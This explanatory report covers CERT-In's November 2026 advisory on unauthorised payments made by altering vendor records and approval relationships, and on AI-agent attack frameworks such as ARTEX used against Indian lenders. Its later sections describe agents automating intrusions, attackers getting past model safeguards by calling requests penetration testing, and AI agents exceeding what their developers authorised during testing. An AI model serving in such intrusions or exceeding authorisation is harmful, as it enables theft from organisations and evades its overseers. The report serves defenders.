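# CERT-In's November 2026 warning on AI-assisted attacks and unauthorised payments in India

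## What CERT-In warned of, and how business payments work in India

On 20 November 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), India's national agency for cyber incidents, warned that attackers were using organisations' own payment systems to make unauthorised payments. The attackers altered stored business records, or the arrangements for approving payments, and then let the ordinary payment process run. CERT-In also warned that attackers were using AI-driven software to break into Indian organisations in several sectors. It published both warnings in advisory CIAD-2026-0062, "Abuse of Business Payment Workflows and Use of AI-Driven ...", which it rated "critical" in severity.

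CERT-In's November advisory covers two categories of incident. The first is the abuse of business payment workflows, the chain of records, approvals and instructions an organisation uses to decide on and make a payment. The second is intrusion using agentic offensive frameworks (AOFs), CERT-In's term for software in which AI agents plan and carry out several stages of a break-in with little human effort. An AI agent here is a program that can work out its own next steps and issue commands to other programs.

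CERT-In received reports of unauthorised payments from outside the agency. It found the AOF activity itself through threat hunting, which means searching systems and network traffic for signs of intruders before anyone has raised an alarm, and it describes that work as separate from the payment cases. Some press coverage linked the two. For example, The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) presents the AI attacks as the cause of the payments in its headline. CERT-In does not say this in its account of the payment incidents, and linking the two categories requires separate evidence.

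### Whom the warning concerns

On 20 November, CERT-In reported unauthorised transactions at technology service providers that support government-linked payments, and at platforms that handle payouts to vendors or business partners. Earlier warnings that autumn had dealt mainly with banks and other financial firms. A technology service provider here is a company that runs software or operations for others, such as the system a public body uses to record whom it owes and approve payments. A payout platform sends payments to many vendors or partners on behalf of client organisations, so each client does not need to build its own connection to a bank.

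Both kinds of company can start bank transfers with other people's money, even if they are not banks. Their clients are also exposed. Business Standard reported on the day of the warning that CERT-In had addressed recommendations to government organisations, payout platforms outside finance, and technology providers. Mint noted that the agency did not name any affected organisations or disclose any amounts.

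The AOF category is broader. CERT-In lists the targets as enterprises, technology and other service providers, government organisations, and academic and research institutions. The second half of the November advisory therefore applies even to a university with no payout business, though the first half does not.

Four other warnings preceded CERT-In's November 2026 warning in less than four weeks. India TV News' *AI-driven cyberattacks could put banks at risk of multi-crore fraud* gives the numbers and ratings of the two from October. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* gives the dates and issuers of the two from early November.

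- **9 October:** CERT-In advisory CIAD-2026-0046, rated critical, on unauthorised transfers through the payment interfaces of financial firms.
- **15 October:** CERT-In advisory CIAD-2026-0049, "AI Agents as Attack Vectors", also rated critical.
- **3 November:** a joint warning to banks and other financial firms from CERT-In and the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), a body of the home ministry.
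- **4 November:** a notice from CERT-In's financial-sector team, which named the attackers "Crafty Falcon".

The last of these updated the advisory of 9 October, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In warns banks, fintech firms of AI-driven fund transfer fraud*. The "financial firms" in the list include fintech companies and non-banking financial companies (NBFCs), which are Indian lenders or finance firms without a full banking licence.

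The October payment advisory and the November one describe different kinds of attack. In the October cases, as Gulf News' *Techie Tonic* explains, attackers stole the credentials for a payment interface and called its transfer functions directly, which let them skip steps such as loan approval and payee verification. In the cases CERT-In described on 20 November, the approval steps could run as usual and still let an unauthorised payment through, because someone had tampered with the records those steps relied on.

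### CERT-In and its advisories

CERT-In began work in January 2004, according to Digital India's page *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (ICERT)*. It sits under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The central government appointed it under Section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000, by a notification of 27 October 2009. CERT-In's (2022) directions to Indian organisations list its statutory functions: to collect, analyse and share information about cyber incidents, to forecast them and issue alerts, to take emergency measures, to coordinate the response, and to publish guidelines, advisories, vulnerability notes and white papers. A separate team inside the agency, CSIRT-Fin, does this work for banking, financial services and insurance.

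In 2025 the agency handled more than 29.44 lakh incidents (about 2.9 million; a lakh is 100,000), according to PIB's *CERT-In* (2026), a briefing from the government's press office. It issued 1,530 alerts, 390 vulnerability notes and 65 advisories that year.

A vulnerability note covers flaws in particular products and lists the versions that users need to update. Its number begins with CIVN. IIT Jodhpur's *Latest Alerts*, the university's running list of CERT-In notices, includes one about the Firefox browser. Advisories have numbers beginning with CIAD. Many also cover software flaws, but advisories can address broader subjects, such as a pattern of attack or a way of working that leaves organisations exposed.

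Around 2016, Tiwari complained in *Cyber Security & the CERT-In* that the agency's advisories and vulnerability notes mostly repeated what software vendors and foreign agencies had already published, often several days late. That criticism does not apply to the November advisory, which draws on incidents reported to CERT-In and on its own threat hunting. But outside readers will find this advisory harder to check than a repeated vendor notice, which they could compare with the original, because CERT-In's description is the main public record of the payment incidents.

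CERT-In can issue binding directions as well as advisories, which are only advice. Mondaq's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team Issues Blueprint For Reducing Exposure*, a law-firm note, traces the agency's authority to issue guidelines and advisories to Section 70B(4)(e), and its authority to issue directions to Section 70B(6). The duty to report incidents comes from the 2022 directions, and the November advisory repeats it.

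### What "critical" signals

"Critical" is one step above "high" in CERT-In's ratings. CERT-In gave "high" to a 2026 advisory on flaws in Apple products that could let an attacker run code on a victim's device, as Business Standard reported in *CERT-In flags security flaws in Apple devices, warns of data exposure*. It gave the same rating to an April 2026 warning that the newest AI models could find software flaws and mount multi-stage attacks without human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*. The April advisory was mostly about what such models could do, whereas the two October advisories and the one of 20 November, all rated critical, concern attacks that had already happened in India.

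Software flaws can be scored with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public method that runs from 0 to 10 and reserves "critical" for 9.0 and above. An altered payment record is not a flaw in a product and has no such score, so the rating on the November advisory is best read as CERT-In's judgement that organisations should act at once. The rating does not measure how many were hit or how much they lost. Because it covers both the payment abuse and the AOF intrusions, readers cannot tell from it which CERT-In considers more serious.

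CERT-In seems to have issued advisories faster in the autumn. If it numbers them in order of issue, it put out 26 in the nearly 24 weeks between the AI warning of 26 April (number 20) and 9 October (number 46), and another 16 in the next six weeks.

### An ordinary vendor payment

Following a normal payment makes it easier to see what the attackers changed. Suppose a hospital in Pune buys bed linen for ₹3 lakh (300,000 rupees) from a textile firm in Solapur, and pays its suppliers through a payout platform. Details differ between organisations, but the order of events is much the same.

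**Registering the vendor.** The textile firm sends the hospital its legal name, tax numbers, bank account number and IFSC, the eleven-character code that identifies a bank branch. A clerk enters these in the vendor file, the list of suppliers in the hospital's accounting software. The hospital then passes the bank details to the payout platform, which stores them as a beneficiary record. This record holds the details, such as name and bank account, that determine where a payee's money goes. The hospital and the platform now each have a copy of the firm's account number, and the platform will use its own copy when it pays.

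At this point the platform or its bank may pre-validate the account by confirming that it exists and that the holder's name matches the name on the form. A common way to do this in India is to send one rupee to the account and read the name that comes back. The check covers the details as they stand on that day, and the platform's rules determine whether it is repeated after a later change.

**Entering the invoice.** The linen arrives and the textile firm sends an invoice. The hospital's accounts staff enter it and compare it with the purchase order (what the hospital agreed to buy) and the delivery receipt (what arrived). If the quantity and price match, the hospital owes ₹3 lakh. This comparison confirms the debt and the amount, but usually not the account number, which the software takes from the beneficiary record. Staff who process hundreds of invoices a week have no reason to retype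 bank details each time, and doing so would introduce errors.

Most organisations use a **maker-checker rule** for payments. One person, the maker, enters a payment or a change to a record, and a different person, the checker, approves it. The rule guards against mistakes and against a dishonest employee acting alone.

The software finds out who may act as checker from an approval relationship, a stored rule that sets who may approve which payment or change. At the hospital, a senior accountant might approve anything up to ₹1 lakh and the head of finance anything above it. The linen bill therefore goes to the head of finance, who sees a supplier's name, an amount and an invoice number on the screen and approves the payment. An approval relationship is data that somebody entered, like a supplier's address, and somebody with the right access can edit it.

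**Sending the instruction.** Once a payment is approved, the platform instructs a bank to make it. It uses an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program can make requests of another. A payment API handles requests to move money. Each request contains the account to debit, the account to credit, the amount and a reference. The platform also sends a credential, in effect a long password, that identifies it to the bank.

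The bank can check that the credential is valid, that the request came from a computer on its approved list, and that the sum and the number of requests are within agreed limits. It normally does not see the invoice or the bed linen, and it relies on the platform to decide that this supplier should receive this money.

On 16 November, four days before CERT-In's warning, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, issued its own advisory on transfers made through APIs. Business Standard reported this in *RBI asks lenders to tighten API security amid rising cyberattack risks*, based on conversations with senior bankers. One banker said that a bank should not assume a request is legitimate just because it arrives through an API, and should check whether the partner properly authorised it. The safeguards under discussion included pre-validation of beneficiary accounts and more frequent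 reconciliation.

**Paying through IMPS or NEFT.** The hospital's bank sends the ₹3 lakh over one of India's transfer systems. The Immediate Payment Service (IMPS), run by the National Payments Corporation of India, delivers money within seconds at any hour. National Electronic Funds Transfer (NEFT), run by the RBI, also works day and night but settles payments in half-hourly batches. Each transfer gets a reference number. The textile firm's bank credits the account whose number appears in the instruction. To get the money back after that, the hospital's bank has to ask the receiving bank, which will ordinarily want the account holder's consent or an official order.

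The speed that helps the textile firm is just as useful to a thief with a mule account, a bank account used to receive stolen money and pass it on. According to an I4C alert of October 2024, covered in Hindustan Times' *I4C issues alert against illegal payment gateways*, criminals looked for people willing to rent out or sell their accounts, usually on Telegram and Facebook, and moved each deposit to another account as soon as it arrived. I4C said they misused banks' bulk payout facilities to do this. A mule account has an ordinary number at an ordinary bank, so a transfer to one looks like any other transfer in the payment system. The money may have passed through several accounts by the time the rightful payee complains.

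**Reconciling the books.** Later that day, or at the end of the month, an accountant at the hospital reconciles the payments, which means comparing the bank statement with the hospital's list of approved payments to find differences. Both show a payment of ₹3 lakh with the same reference number, so the accountant ticks it off. The textile firm does a similar check and marks the invoice as paid. If the money had not arrived, the firm would have telephoned the hospital when the bill became overdue, perhaps weeks later.

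### Who holds which record

This payment involves four organisations besides the hospital: the supplier, the platform and two banks. Each holds only some of the records.

| Record | Who holds it | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's true account details | The supplier and its bank | Where the money ought to go |
| Vendor file | The hospital | Which suppliers the hospital may pay |
| Purchase order, delivery receipt, invoice | The hospital, with the supplier keeping its own copies | Whether the hospital owes the money, and how much |
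| Beneficiary record | The payout platform | Where the money will in fact go |
| Approval relationships | Whoever runs the approval software, here the platform | Whose approval counts |
| Payment instruction | The platform sends it, and the hospital's bank keeps a copy | What the bank does |
| Bank statement and transfer reference | The hospital's bank | What left the hospital's account |
| Credit entry | The bank that receives the money | What arrived, and in which account |

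The arrangement in the table is fairly cautious, because the hospital keeps its own vendor file and invoices. Other clients hand over more. A public body might have a technology provider run the entire workflow. The vendor file, invoices, beneficiary records and approval relationships may then all sit in the provider's system, where the body's staff log in to approve payments. The maker and the checker may still be two people in different offices, but both see data from the same database. Of the records in the table, such a client might hold only a bank statement.

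## How a payment can pass every check and still be unauthorised

CERT-In sets out how the payment thefts worked in four short points. In the incidents that organisations reported to it, attackers:

- misused business applications and workflows run by service providers, "rather than direct exploitation of payment APIs alone";
- altered business records or approval relationships that determine payments, and then used the legitimate payment process;
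- relied on trusted systems and established approval procedures, so that the payments did not immediately look suspicious;
- took advantage of gaps in independent verification, in reconciliation and in the review of changes to business records.

Independent verification means checking a change against a source that an attacker inside the first system cannot alter, for example by telephoning the supplier.

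The four points describe one way of stealing, which succeeds because nobody compares the changed record with anything outside the software that holds it. CERT-In does not say that every incident had all four features, and its word "alone" allows for cases in which attackers also abused a payment API. The word "immediately" also matters, because somebody must have noticed eventually, or the agency would have had no reports to describe. The Hacker News left out "immediately" and wrote that the payments went through without raising any alert.

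This method can be called **record alteration**. Someone changes a beneficiary record, a payment instruction or an approval relationship without authorisation, and an ordinary payment then follows. If no payment follows, the organisation has a security breach but has not lost money this way.

Changing a beneficiary record sends a real supplier's money to another account. Changing an approval relationship gives approval power to someone who should not have it. When approved payments wait in a queue for the next scheduled run, an attacker can change a payment instruction by replacing the account number after the approver has looked at it. The definition includes beneficiary records and payment instructions as an interpretation of CERT-In's phrase "business records", though it is hard to think of records that determine a payment more directly.

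### Three questions about a payment

To decide whether a payment should go ahead, an organisation has to check whether the request came from the person or system it appears to come from, whether the approver is entitled to approve it, and whether the underlying records are true. The records are true if the supplier exists, the debt is real and the account belongs to the supplier. CERT-In makes a similar distinction when it tells organisations to verify the business records and the authority for a payment as well as the request.

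Software is good at testing whether a request carries the right credential, but someone who has stolen the credential passes that test too.

To test entitlement, the software looks up the approval relationship, so the result is only as good as the stored rule.

Testing whether the records are true is much harder from inside the system. A thief's account number has the same format as a supplier's, so nobody can tell from the digits whose account it is. Somebody has to ask the supplier, or a bank that can look up the account holder's name. Most organisations do this once, when they register the supplier, and rely on the stored details from then on.

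Because of that reliance, a payment can pass the checks on the request and the approver even though the underlying record is false. The system generates a genuine request from the false record, and someone entitled to approve it does so.

### An invented example: ₹48 lakh for twelve pumps

In this invented example, a state water board owes a pump maker in Coimbatore ₹48 lakh (4.8 million rupees) for twelve pumps. A technology provider runs the board's payment workflow and stores its vendor details, invoices and approval relationships.

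On Monday an attacker signs in with a login stolen from one of the provider's support staff. Support staff can correct vendor details without a second person's approval, because clients often ask them to fix typing errors. The attacker replaces the pump maker's bank account number and branch code with those of a mule account, but leaves the company's name, address and tax number unchanged. On Thursday the board makes its weekly payments.

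| Check | What it compares | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Each user's password and one-time code, with those the system expects | The board's real clerk and real finance director sign in |
| Invoice match | The invoice, with the purchase order and the delivery receipt | The board ordered twelve pumps, received twelve and owes ₹48 lakh |
| Duplicate search | The invoice number, with the numbers of paid invoices | The board has not paid this invoice before |
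| Vendor status | The pump maker's name and tax number, with the list of approved vendors | The pump maker is an approved vendor |
| Maker-checker | The login that entered the payment, with the login that approved it | The clerk and the director are different people |
| Approval limit | The amount and the director's login, with the approval relationship | The director may approve up to ₹1 crore (10 million rupees) |
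| Director's review | The name, amount and invoice number on the screen, with the invoice | All three agree, and the screen does not show the account number |
| Instruction check | The account number in the payment instruction, with the beneficiary record | The software copied the number from that record |
| Bank's checks | The credential, the sending computer and the amount, with the bank's approved list and limits | The provider sent the instruction in its usual way |
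| Reconciliation | The bank statement, with the list of approved payments | Both show ₹48 lakh and the same reference number |

Only the instruction check tests the payee's account number, and it compares the number with the record it came from. The other checks are sound, and several would catch a fake invoice or a second payment of the same bill. The board's staff did nothing wrong on Thursday. The clerk entered a genuine invoice, and the director approved a debt that the board owed to a real supplier. Only staff at the pump maker and its bank could have recognised the account number as false, and nobody showed it to them.

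The table leaves out pre-validation, which the provider carried out only when the pump maker registered. If the provider had repeated it on Monday, the check might have returned a different name and stopped the change.

Each of the gaps in CERT-In's last point occurred during this week. On Monday, nobody independently verified the change by asking the pump maker whether it had moved banks. Nobody reviewed the change between Monday and Thursday either. The provider's log recorded the edit, but it looked like routine work by a valid user, and nobody was reading the log for changed bank details. The board did reconcile after Thursday, but it compared the bank statement with its own list of payments. Comparing the statement with the pump maker's list of receipts would have exposed the theft.

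The board can prevent the loss by restoring the old account number before Thursday's payment run. After that, it has to try to recover the money.

The theft will probably come to light when the pump maker calls about its overdue invoice. The board's clerk will see it marked as paid, with a bank reference, and reasonably suggest that the pump maker check again. Days can pass before either side thinks to compare account numbers.

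### How a changed approval relationship defeats maker-checker

Now suppose the attacker leaves the pump maker's details alone but has stolen two logins at the water board. One belongs to a clerk who enters payments, and the other to an engineer who moved to a different office last year and whose account nobody closed. Neither login can approve a payment.

On Monday the attacker, again using the provider's support login, edits the approval relationships so that the engineer's login can approve payments of up to ₹50 lakh. On Thursday a ₹48 lakh refund of a contractor's deposit is entered under the clerk's login and approved under the engineer's. This board requires no purchase order for such refunds. The software checks that the two logins are different and that the amount is within the engineer's limit, then lets the payment through.

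The payment has met the maker-checker rule, but one attacker has acted as both maker and checker. An attacker with only the clerk's login could get the same result by changing a different setting, the amount above which a payment needs a second approval. If the board normally sets this at ₹1 lakh, raising it to ₹50 lakh would let payments of up to ₹50 lakh go through without a checker.

Maker-checker assumes that the two logins belong to two people who judge the payment separately, and that neither of them can change the list of approvers.

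The finance director in the pump example was entitled to approve the payment. The engineer was not, and the software accepted the approval only because the stored rule was false. Checking entitlement is therefore partly a matter of checking records, because a system that looks up authority in a table cannot detect tampering with that table.

The two versions would probably be discovered differently. When an attacker diverts a payment that is really owed, the unpaid supplier eventually complains. An invented refund leaves no one unpaid, so the board would have to find it in its own records, perhaps months later when an auditor compares deposits received with deposits returned. CERT-In mentions both altered records and altered approval relationships but does not say how many incidents involved each.

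### Clark and Wilson's model

Computer scientists had a theory of this problem long before payout platforms existed. In 1987 David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a paper comparing military and commercial security policy. Military policy at the time was mostly about controlling who could read a document. Clark and Wilson argued that a business usually has more to fear from someone changing its data than from someone reading it.

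That October, the US National Bureau of Standards and three other bodies sponsored a three-day workshop in response to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

In Clark and Wilson's model, the data in a commercial system represent something outside it. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* gives the examples of a stock list and a set of ledgers, which a company can check by counting its stock or money. Clark and Wilson set out three main requirements for keeping the data accurate.

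Under the rule of **well-formed transactions**, users can change important data only through approved programs that keep it consistent. The classic example is double-entry bookkeeping, where each entry in one account needs a balancing entry in another. When information arrives from outside, such as a form a clerk types in, a related rule requires the program to turn it into valid data or reject it.

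**Separation of duty** means dividing a task among several people. In Clark and Wilson's purchasing example, different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise payment. Someone who could do all four could pay a fictitious company, and the books would still balance. The system therefore keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. Anyone who can change that list must not be able to run the programs it governs.

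Someone has to check periodically that the stored data match what they represent in the outside world. Clark and Wilson called this match external consistency. Internal consistency means only that the stored data agree with one another.

If the data were valid at the last successful check, and every transaction since then keeps valid data valid, the data are still valid after any number of transactions. But this doesn't guarantee anything about a transaction that starts from invalid data.

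Thursday's payment run meets this standard because it pays the right supplier the right amount when the beneficiary record is correct. But Monday's edit had made the starting data invalid, and the run made a payment based on it.

In both versions of the theft, therefore, the requirement that fails is the check against outside information. In the pump example, nobody compared the new account number with records held by the pump maker or its bank. The instruction check and the reconciliation tested only whether internal records agreed with each other, and they still did after the theft.

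Other requirements fail too, depending on how the attacker makes the change. The provider's editing screen accepted any account number in the right format, which breaks the rule about information arriving from outside. An attacker who wrote directly to the database would break the more basic rule that changes must go through approved programs. CERT-In's reference to misused business applications suggests that attackers used the editing screen, though the agency does not explain how they made their changes. Separation of duty also fails when an attacker changes an approval relationship, because the same attacker edits the list of approvers and then uses it.

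The model also helps to explain why this weakness is so common. Clark and Wilson recognised that a computer cannot normally observe the world directly, so they relied largely on separation of duty to keep records true. If several people handle different parts of a purchase, they would all have to conspire to falsify it. Recruiting accomplices is risky for a dishonest employee, but an outsider who has stolen several logins does not need any.

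Bank details are also harder to check than stock. A company can count the pumps in its own warehouse, but to confirm a supplier's account number it has to contact the supplier or the supplier's bank, using a telephone number or address that the attacker could not have changed in the same vendor file.

### Which other frauds count as record alteration

Many payment frauds end with money in a mule account. One of these frauds is record alteration if restoring every record in the payment workflow to its true state just before the payment would have stopped the theft. If the theft would have worked anyway, the organisation needs to look for the weakness elsewhere.

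The attacks on financial firms that CERT-In and I4C described in early November mostly fall outside the definition. Hindustan Times reported that the attackers targeted automated disbursement systems and payment APIs, sent money to mule accounts at several banks, and deleted records to hinder investigation. A forged request sent straight to a payment API already contains the thief's account number, so restoring the firm's supplier records would not stop it. Deleting records after the payment may hide the theft, but it does not cause the payment.

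In its 3 November warning, CERT-In told financial firms to make sure payments go out only after all required checks and approvals. That is good advice against a forged request, which skips those steps, but it would not have stopped the water board's ₹48 lakh payment, which had been through all of them.

I4C warned about the "boss scam" on 22 June 2026, and ANI's *Boss Scam* (2026) describes how it works. Criminals posing as a regulator, such as the Reserve Bank of India, send a senior executive a file that supposedly deals with an urgent compliance problem. Opening the file installs malware that takes over the executive's WhatsApp session. The criminals then message finance staff from the executive's real account and tell them to pay a mule account at once. People Matters' *Fake bosses, real losses* describes the scam as exploiting trust, authority and urgency instead of breaching financial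 systems directly.

An employee who obeys such a message enters a new payment to a new payee. This is not record alteration, because the existing records were true and did not affect the outcome. NDTV's *Cyber Crime Centre Warns Of 'Boss Scam' Targeting Companies* also reported that criminals sometimes saved their own telephone number in the contact list under the chief executive's name. This is closer to record alteration, and correcting the false entry might well stop the fraud. But a contact list is not part of the payment workflow, and the payment still depends on an employee believing the message.

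A different kind of impersonation does meet the definition. In business email fraud, a criminal may pose as a supplier and ask a clerk to update the supplier's bank details. The clerk makes the change, and the next payment run sends the criminal the money. Restoring the old details before then would have prevented the theft. The clerk had permission to edit the record, but only the supplier can decide where its money should go, and it never agreed to the change. Some business email fraud is therefore record alteration by deceiving someone instead of stealing a login.

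A deceived clerk has received a message and can question it. I4C advised companies to confirm urgent payment requests and account changes by voice call or in person. But nobody at the water board received a message on Monday, so nobody had a reason to call. They would have called only if the board or its provider phoned to confirm every change of bank details, whoever had entered it.

An insider who changes a supplier's account number to steal the money also commits record alteration. The system may permit the edit, but being allowed to edit supplier records does not authorise the insider to redirect a supplier's money. The log entry can look the same if an outsider makes the change using the insider's login. CERT-In refers to "attackers" throughout and does not say whether anyone inside the affected organisations helped them.

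Asking the supplier to confirm the new account number would expose fraud by an insider or an outsider equally well. Stronger sign-in checks can keep out an outsider with a stolen password, but they don't stop an employee who signs in as usual. Requiring a second person to approve every change of bank details is a good obstacle to one dishonest employee, but a weaker one to an outsider with two stolen logins.

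The 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, is the best-known case of thieves using an institution's own payment channel. According to an FBI affidavit published by the US Department of Justice, hackers reached the bank's terminals for SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment messages. From those terminals they wrote, authenticated and sent messages telling the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to transfer money out of Bangladesh Bank's account. They tried to take nearly $1 billion. About $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines opened in May 2015 under fictitious names. Another $20 million went to Sri Lanka, where the receiving bank stopped it.

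Swift, which runs the network, told its customers that attackers in such cases had obtained valid operator credentials with authority to create, approve and submit messages. Those credentials were enough to satisfy a rule requiring one person to enter a payment and another to approve it.

The Bangladesh Bank theft resembles the water board's second case, in which stolen logins entered and approved an invented refund, but the Bangladesh Bank thieves used authority that the real operators already had. They did not need to edit a list of approvers, and they wrote the false payee details into new messages. The theft would have worked with every earlier record intact, so it was not record alteration. Protecting the operators' credentials would have addressed it directly. At the water board, the engineer's stolen login was harmless until somebody changed its approval limit, and a review of that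 change could have stopped the payment.

Valid credentials also don't show who used them. A decade after the theft, Bangladeshi police had drafted a charge sheet naming 64 people and institutions as suspects, according to Bangladesh Chronicle's *Reserve heist*. Ten were Bangladeshis, including the central bank's governor at the time of the theft. The draft was still with the Attorney General's Office for legal advice, and the allegations had not reached trial.

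After sending the fraudulent messages, the thieves used malware to delete them from the bank's database, according to a US Department of Justice affidavit. The affidavit also describes a more elaborate deception at a Vietnamese bank in late 2015. An outside company managed that bank's connection to SWIFT and stored a copy of each message on its own server, where the bank's employees read them. Just before an employee opened a copy that would have revealed a fraudulent message, the attackers' software altered it. The alterations did not cause the payments, but they defeated reconciliation because employees were comparing the bank's payments with records that the attackers could rewrite. The same weakness matters for any client whose provider holds all the records.

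## What AI attack frameworks do, and the campaign against Indian lenders

An outsider who wants to alter a payment record or forge a payment instruction must first get into a system that handles payments. Agentic offensive frameworks (AOFs) automate much of that work by looking for a way into an organisation's computers and then for a route to other systems. Before its November advisory, CERT-In had spent six weeks warning banks, NBFCs and fintech firms about thefts through payment APIs, and had grown steadily more confident that the thieves were using AOFs.

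### How an AOF works

ARTEX is a widely used AOF. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 as a free, open-source tool for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* describes how it works. The operator enters a target and an objective in ordinary language. ARTEX breaks the objective into smaller tasks and assigns them to specialised AI agents, which run existing security tools against the target. The results determine what the agents try next. The operator can follow the process on a dashboard and step in at any point.

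ARTEX has no language model of its own. The operator connects it to an outside model of their choice, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models or the Chinese model DeepSeek. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) examined attackers' copies of ARTEX and found that most used Chinese models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. DeepSeek's Flash models, which were capable and fairly cheap, were the most popular. The FBI saw no safeguards take effect in them when attackers presented their requests as penetration testing. If an AI company closes an attacker's account, the attacker can connect the same framework to another company's model.

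The developer took ARTEX offline on 8 October after reports of abuse. Copies and adapted versions are still circulating, along with a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO.

A criminal can also ask a chatbot for advice, but then has to understand the answer, type the commands, read the output and return with another question, which limits the attack to that person's pace. An AOF sends the result of each command straight back to the model, so the attack can continue with nobody at the keyboard.

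A conventional vulnerability scanner also runs unattended, working through predefined checks and listing the weaknesses it finds. A person then has to work out which could lead to anything valuable. An AOF may run a scanner as one of its tools, but it also tries to exploit the weaknesses and uses any access it gains to look for more.

CERT-In's advisory of 15 October also covers AI agents that reached live Indian systems during testing by AI companies. Those agents went beyond what their developers had authorised, whereas someone who directs an AOF at a lender intends to break in.

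### Five techniques

CERT-In's November advisory describes five techniques that AOFs use. Human intruders have long used all five, but AOFs reduce the time and skill needed.

Automated reconnaissance means collecting information about a target, such as which of its systems can be reached from the internet, what software they run and who works there. A language model can read staff pages and research papers in addition to scan results. The FBI considers ARTEX particularly good at finding systems that get less attention than an organisation's main applications, including supplier portals, partner portals and old services that nobody has switched off. Payout platforms and technology providers depend on such portals to deal with their clients.

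AOFs can also quickly adapt known exploits, which are methods of taking advantage of software flaws. A published exploit often fails against a particular system because the version or settings differ, so it needs rewriting. An AOF can rewrite the exploit, run it, read the error message and try again. In the campaign against lenders, CERT-In found large numbers of attack scripts that did the same thing with small differences, each refined soon after the last. It considered this pattern consistent with AI-written code.

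One operator can use parallel agents to attack several systems or organisations at once. The security company CrowdStrike said a Chinese group had used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. A small team would struggle to match that rate of nearly 13 a day by hand.

When one method fails, the agents try another, which makes an attack harder to stop. A defender who blocks one attempt may face a quite different one a few minutes later. The developer of Cairn, another open-source framework, describes it as a general problem-solving engine that searches for a path from a starting point to a goal.

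The last technique is the use of valid credentials and trust relationships. An attacker with a real user's password can sign in without exploiting any flaw. In a trust relationship, one system accepts requests from another with few further checks, as a bank does with a lender's payment software. Breaking into one company can therefore give an attacker access to many others. The FBI cited an ARTEX attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup that gave the intruders access to more than 2,250 downstream organisations. This activity is hard to spot in a log because it uses logins and connections the organisation set up itself.

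### Thefts through lenders' payment systems

Lenders are unusually exposed to this kind of theft because they routinely pay people they have never paid before. An NBFC typically keeps lending money in a bank account, and its software instructs the bank through a payment API to pay each new borrower. A busy lender normally pays dozens of new people a day, so a few mule accounts among them do not stand out.

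Criminals were stealing from Indian lenders through their payment APIs before ARTEX existed. On 6 and 7 August 2025, thieves made 1,782 transfers from the accounts of the lender Whizdm Finance to 656 bank accounts, according to Gour (2025) in *Bengaluru Cyber Fraud*. The company lost nearly ₹48 crore (480 million rupees). Police said two men in Dubai had hired hackers from Hong Kong to manipulate its API systems. Gour's report of the police account does not mention AI.

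The next year's thefts came closer together. On 8 and 9 October 2026, two NBFCs in Mumbai lost about $2 million in more than 700 instant transfers from their accounts at ICICI Bank. Reuters took these figures from a police complaint, in a report that Business Standard carried as *RBI steps up scrutiny of banks' cyber defences amid rising AI-led attacks*. The complaint blamed a compromised API link between the lenders and the bank. A person familiar with the regulator's thinking told Reuters that hackers saw smaller lenders, non-bank lenders and their outside suppliers as "softer targets".

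CERT-In issued CIAD-2026-0046, its advisory on stolen API credentials, on 9 October. In Reuters' summary, the hackers were "possibly" using AI-assisted tools.

Six days later, CERT-In reported in CIAD-2026-0049 that attackers were using AI, which it had previously treated as only a possibility. Through threat hunting and forensic analysis, it had found a financially motivated campaign that used publicly available AI frameworks against Indian organisations. The frameworks had cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours. Several agents worked in parallel, in operations lasting from hours to days. When victims made incomplete repairs, the attackers returned within days and on a larger scale.

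CERT-In did not say how many cases the phrase "a few hours" was based on, or what the final impact was in each. It also gave no loss figures, as Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* points out. It did not say that the victims were lenders. The campaign it described was probably the same as the one against Indian lenders, or overlapped with it, since CERT-In later reported the same kind of repeat attacks on financial firms and, in its 3 November warning, referred those firms to both October advisories.

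In that warning, CERT-In and I4C, the home ministry's cybercrime centre, said that attackers were using AI agents against financial firms. Individual cases involved unauthorised transactions of several crores, India TV reported. The attackers got in through software the firms had not updated, or through badly configured servers that anyone could reach from the internet. Some of these servers handled customers' complaints, and an intruder who controls such a server may be able to reach systems that can make payments.

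### Crafty Falcon

On 4 November CERT-In's financial-sector team, CSIRT-Fin, named the attacker as Crafty Falcon. It said that this AI-assisted "threat actor" (a person or group behind attacks) stole money by using victims' own payment and disbursement APIs. The reported victims included NBFCs, digital lending platforms, payment aggregators (companies that collect payments for merchants) and cryptocurrency exchanges. At the exchanges, the attackers stole the secret keys that control customers' holdings.

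CSIRT-Fin named ARTEX, Cairn and two similar frameworks, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI, as tools used against these firms. According to Rediff's *Cert-In Warns BFSI Sector Of AI-Assisted 'Crafty Falcon' Cyber Attacks* (2026), it said the tools could carry out complete attacks autonomously. Hindustan Times gave a more cautious account of the same notice, in which the tools carried out several stages of an attack with limited human involvement.

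Some of the latest victims had already received warnings that CERT-In sent only to selected firms, and had tried to fix their systems. CSIRT-Fin said the attackers had deliberately targeted such firms again, including after incomplete repairs. For example, a lender that replaces a stolen API credential remains exposed if the attacker can still enter the server that stored it. In some cases the attackers had entered through a test system that shared credentials or a network connection with the live one, so repairing only the live system would not have kept them out.

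The attackers also chose weekends, holidays and other times when few people were watching. Software can run at any hour, so this timing suggests a person planned the thefts around the victims' working week.

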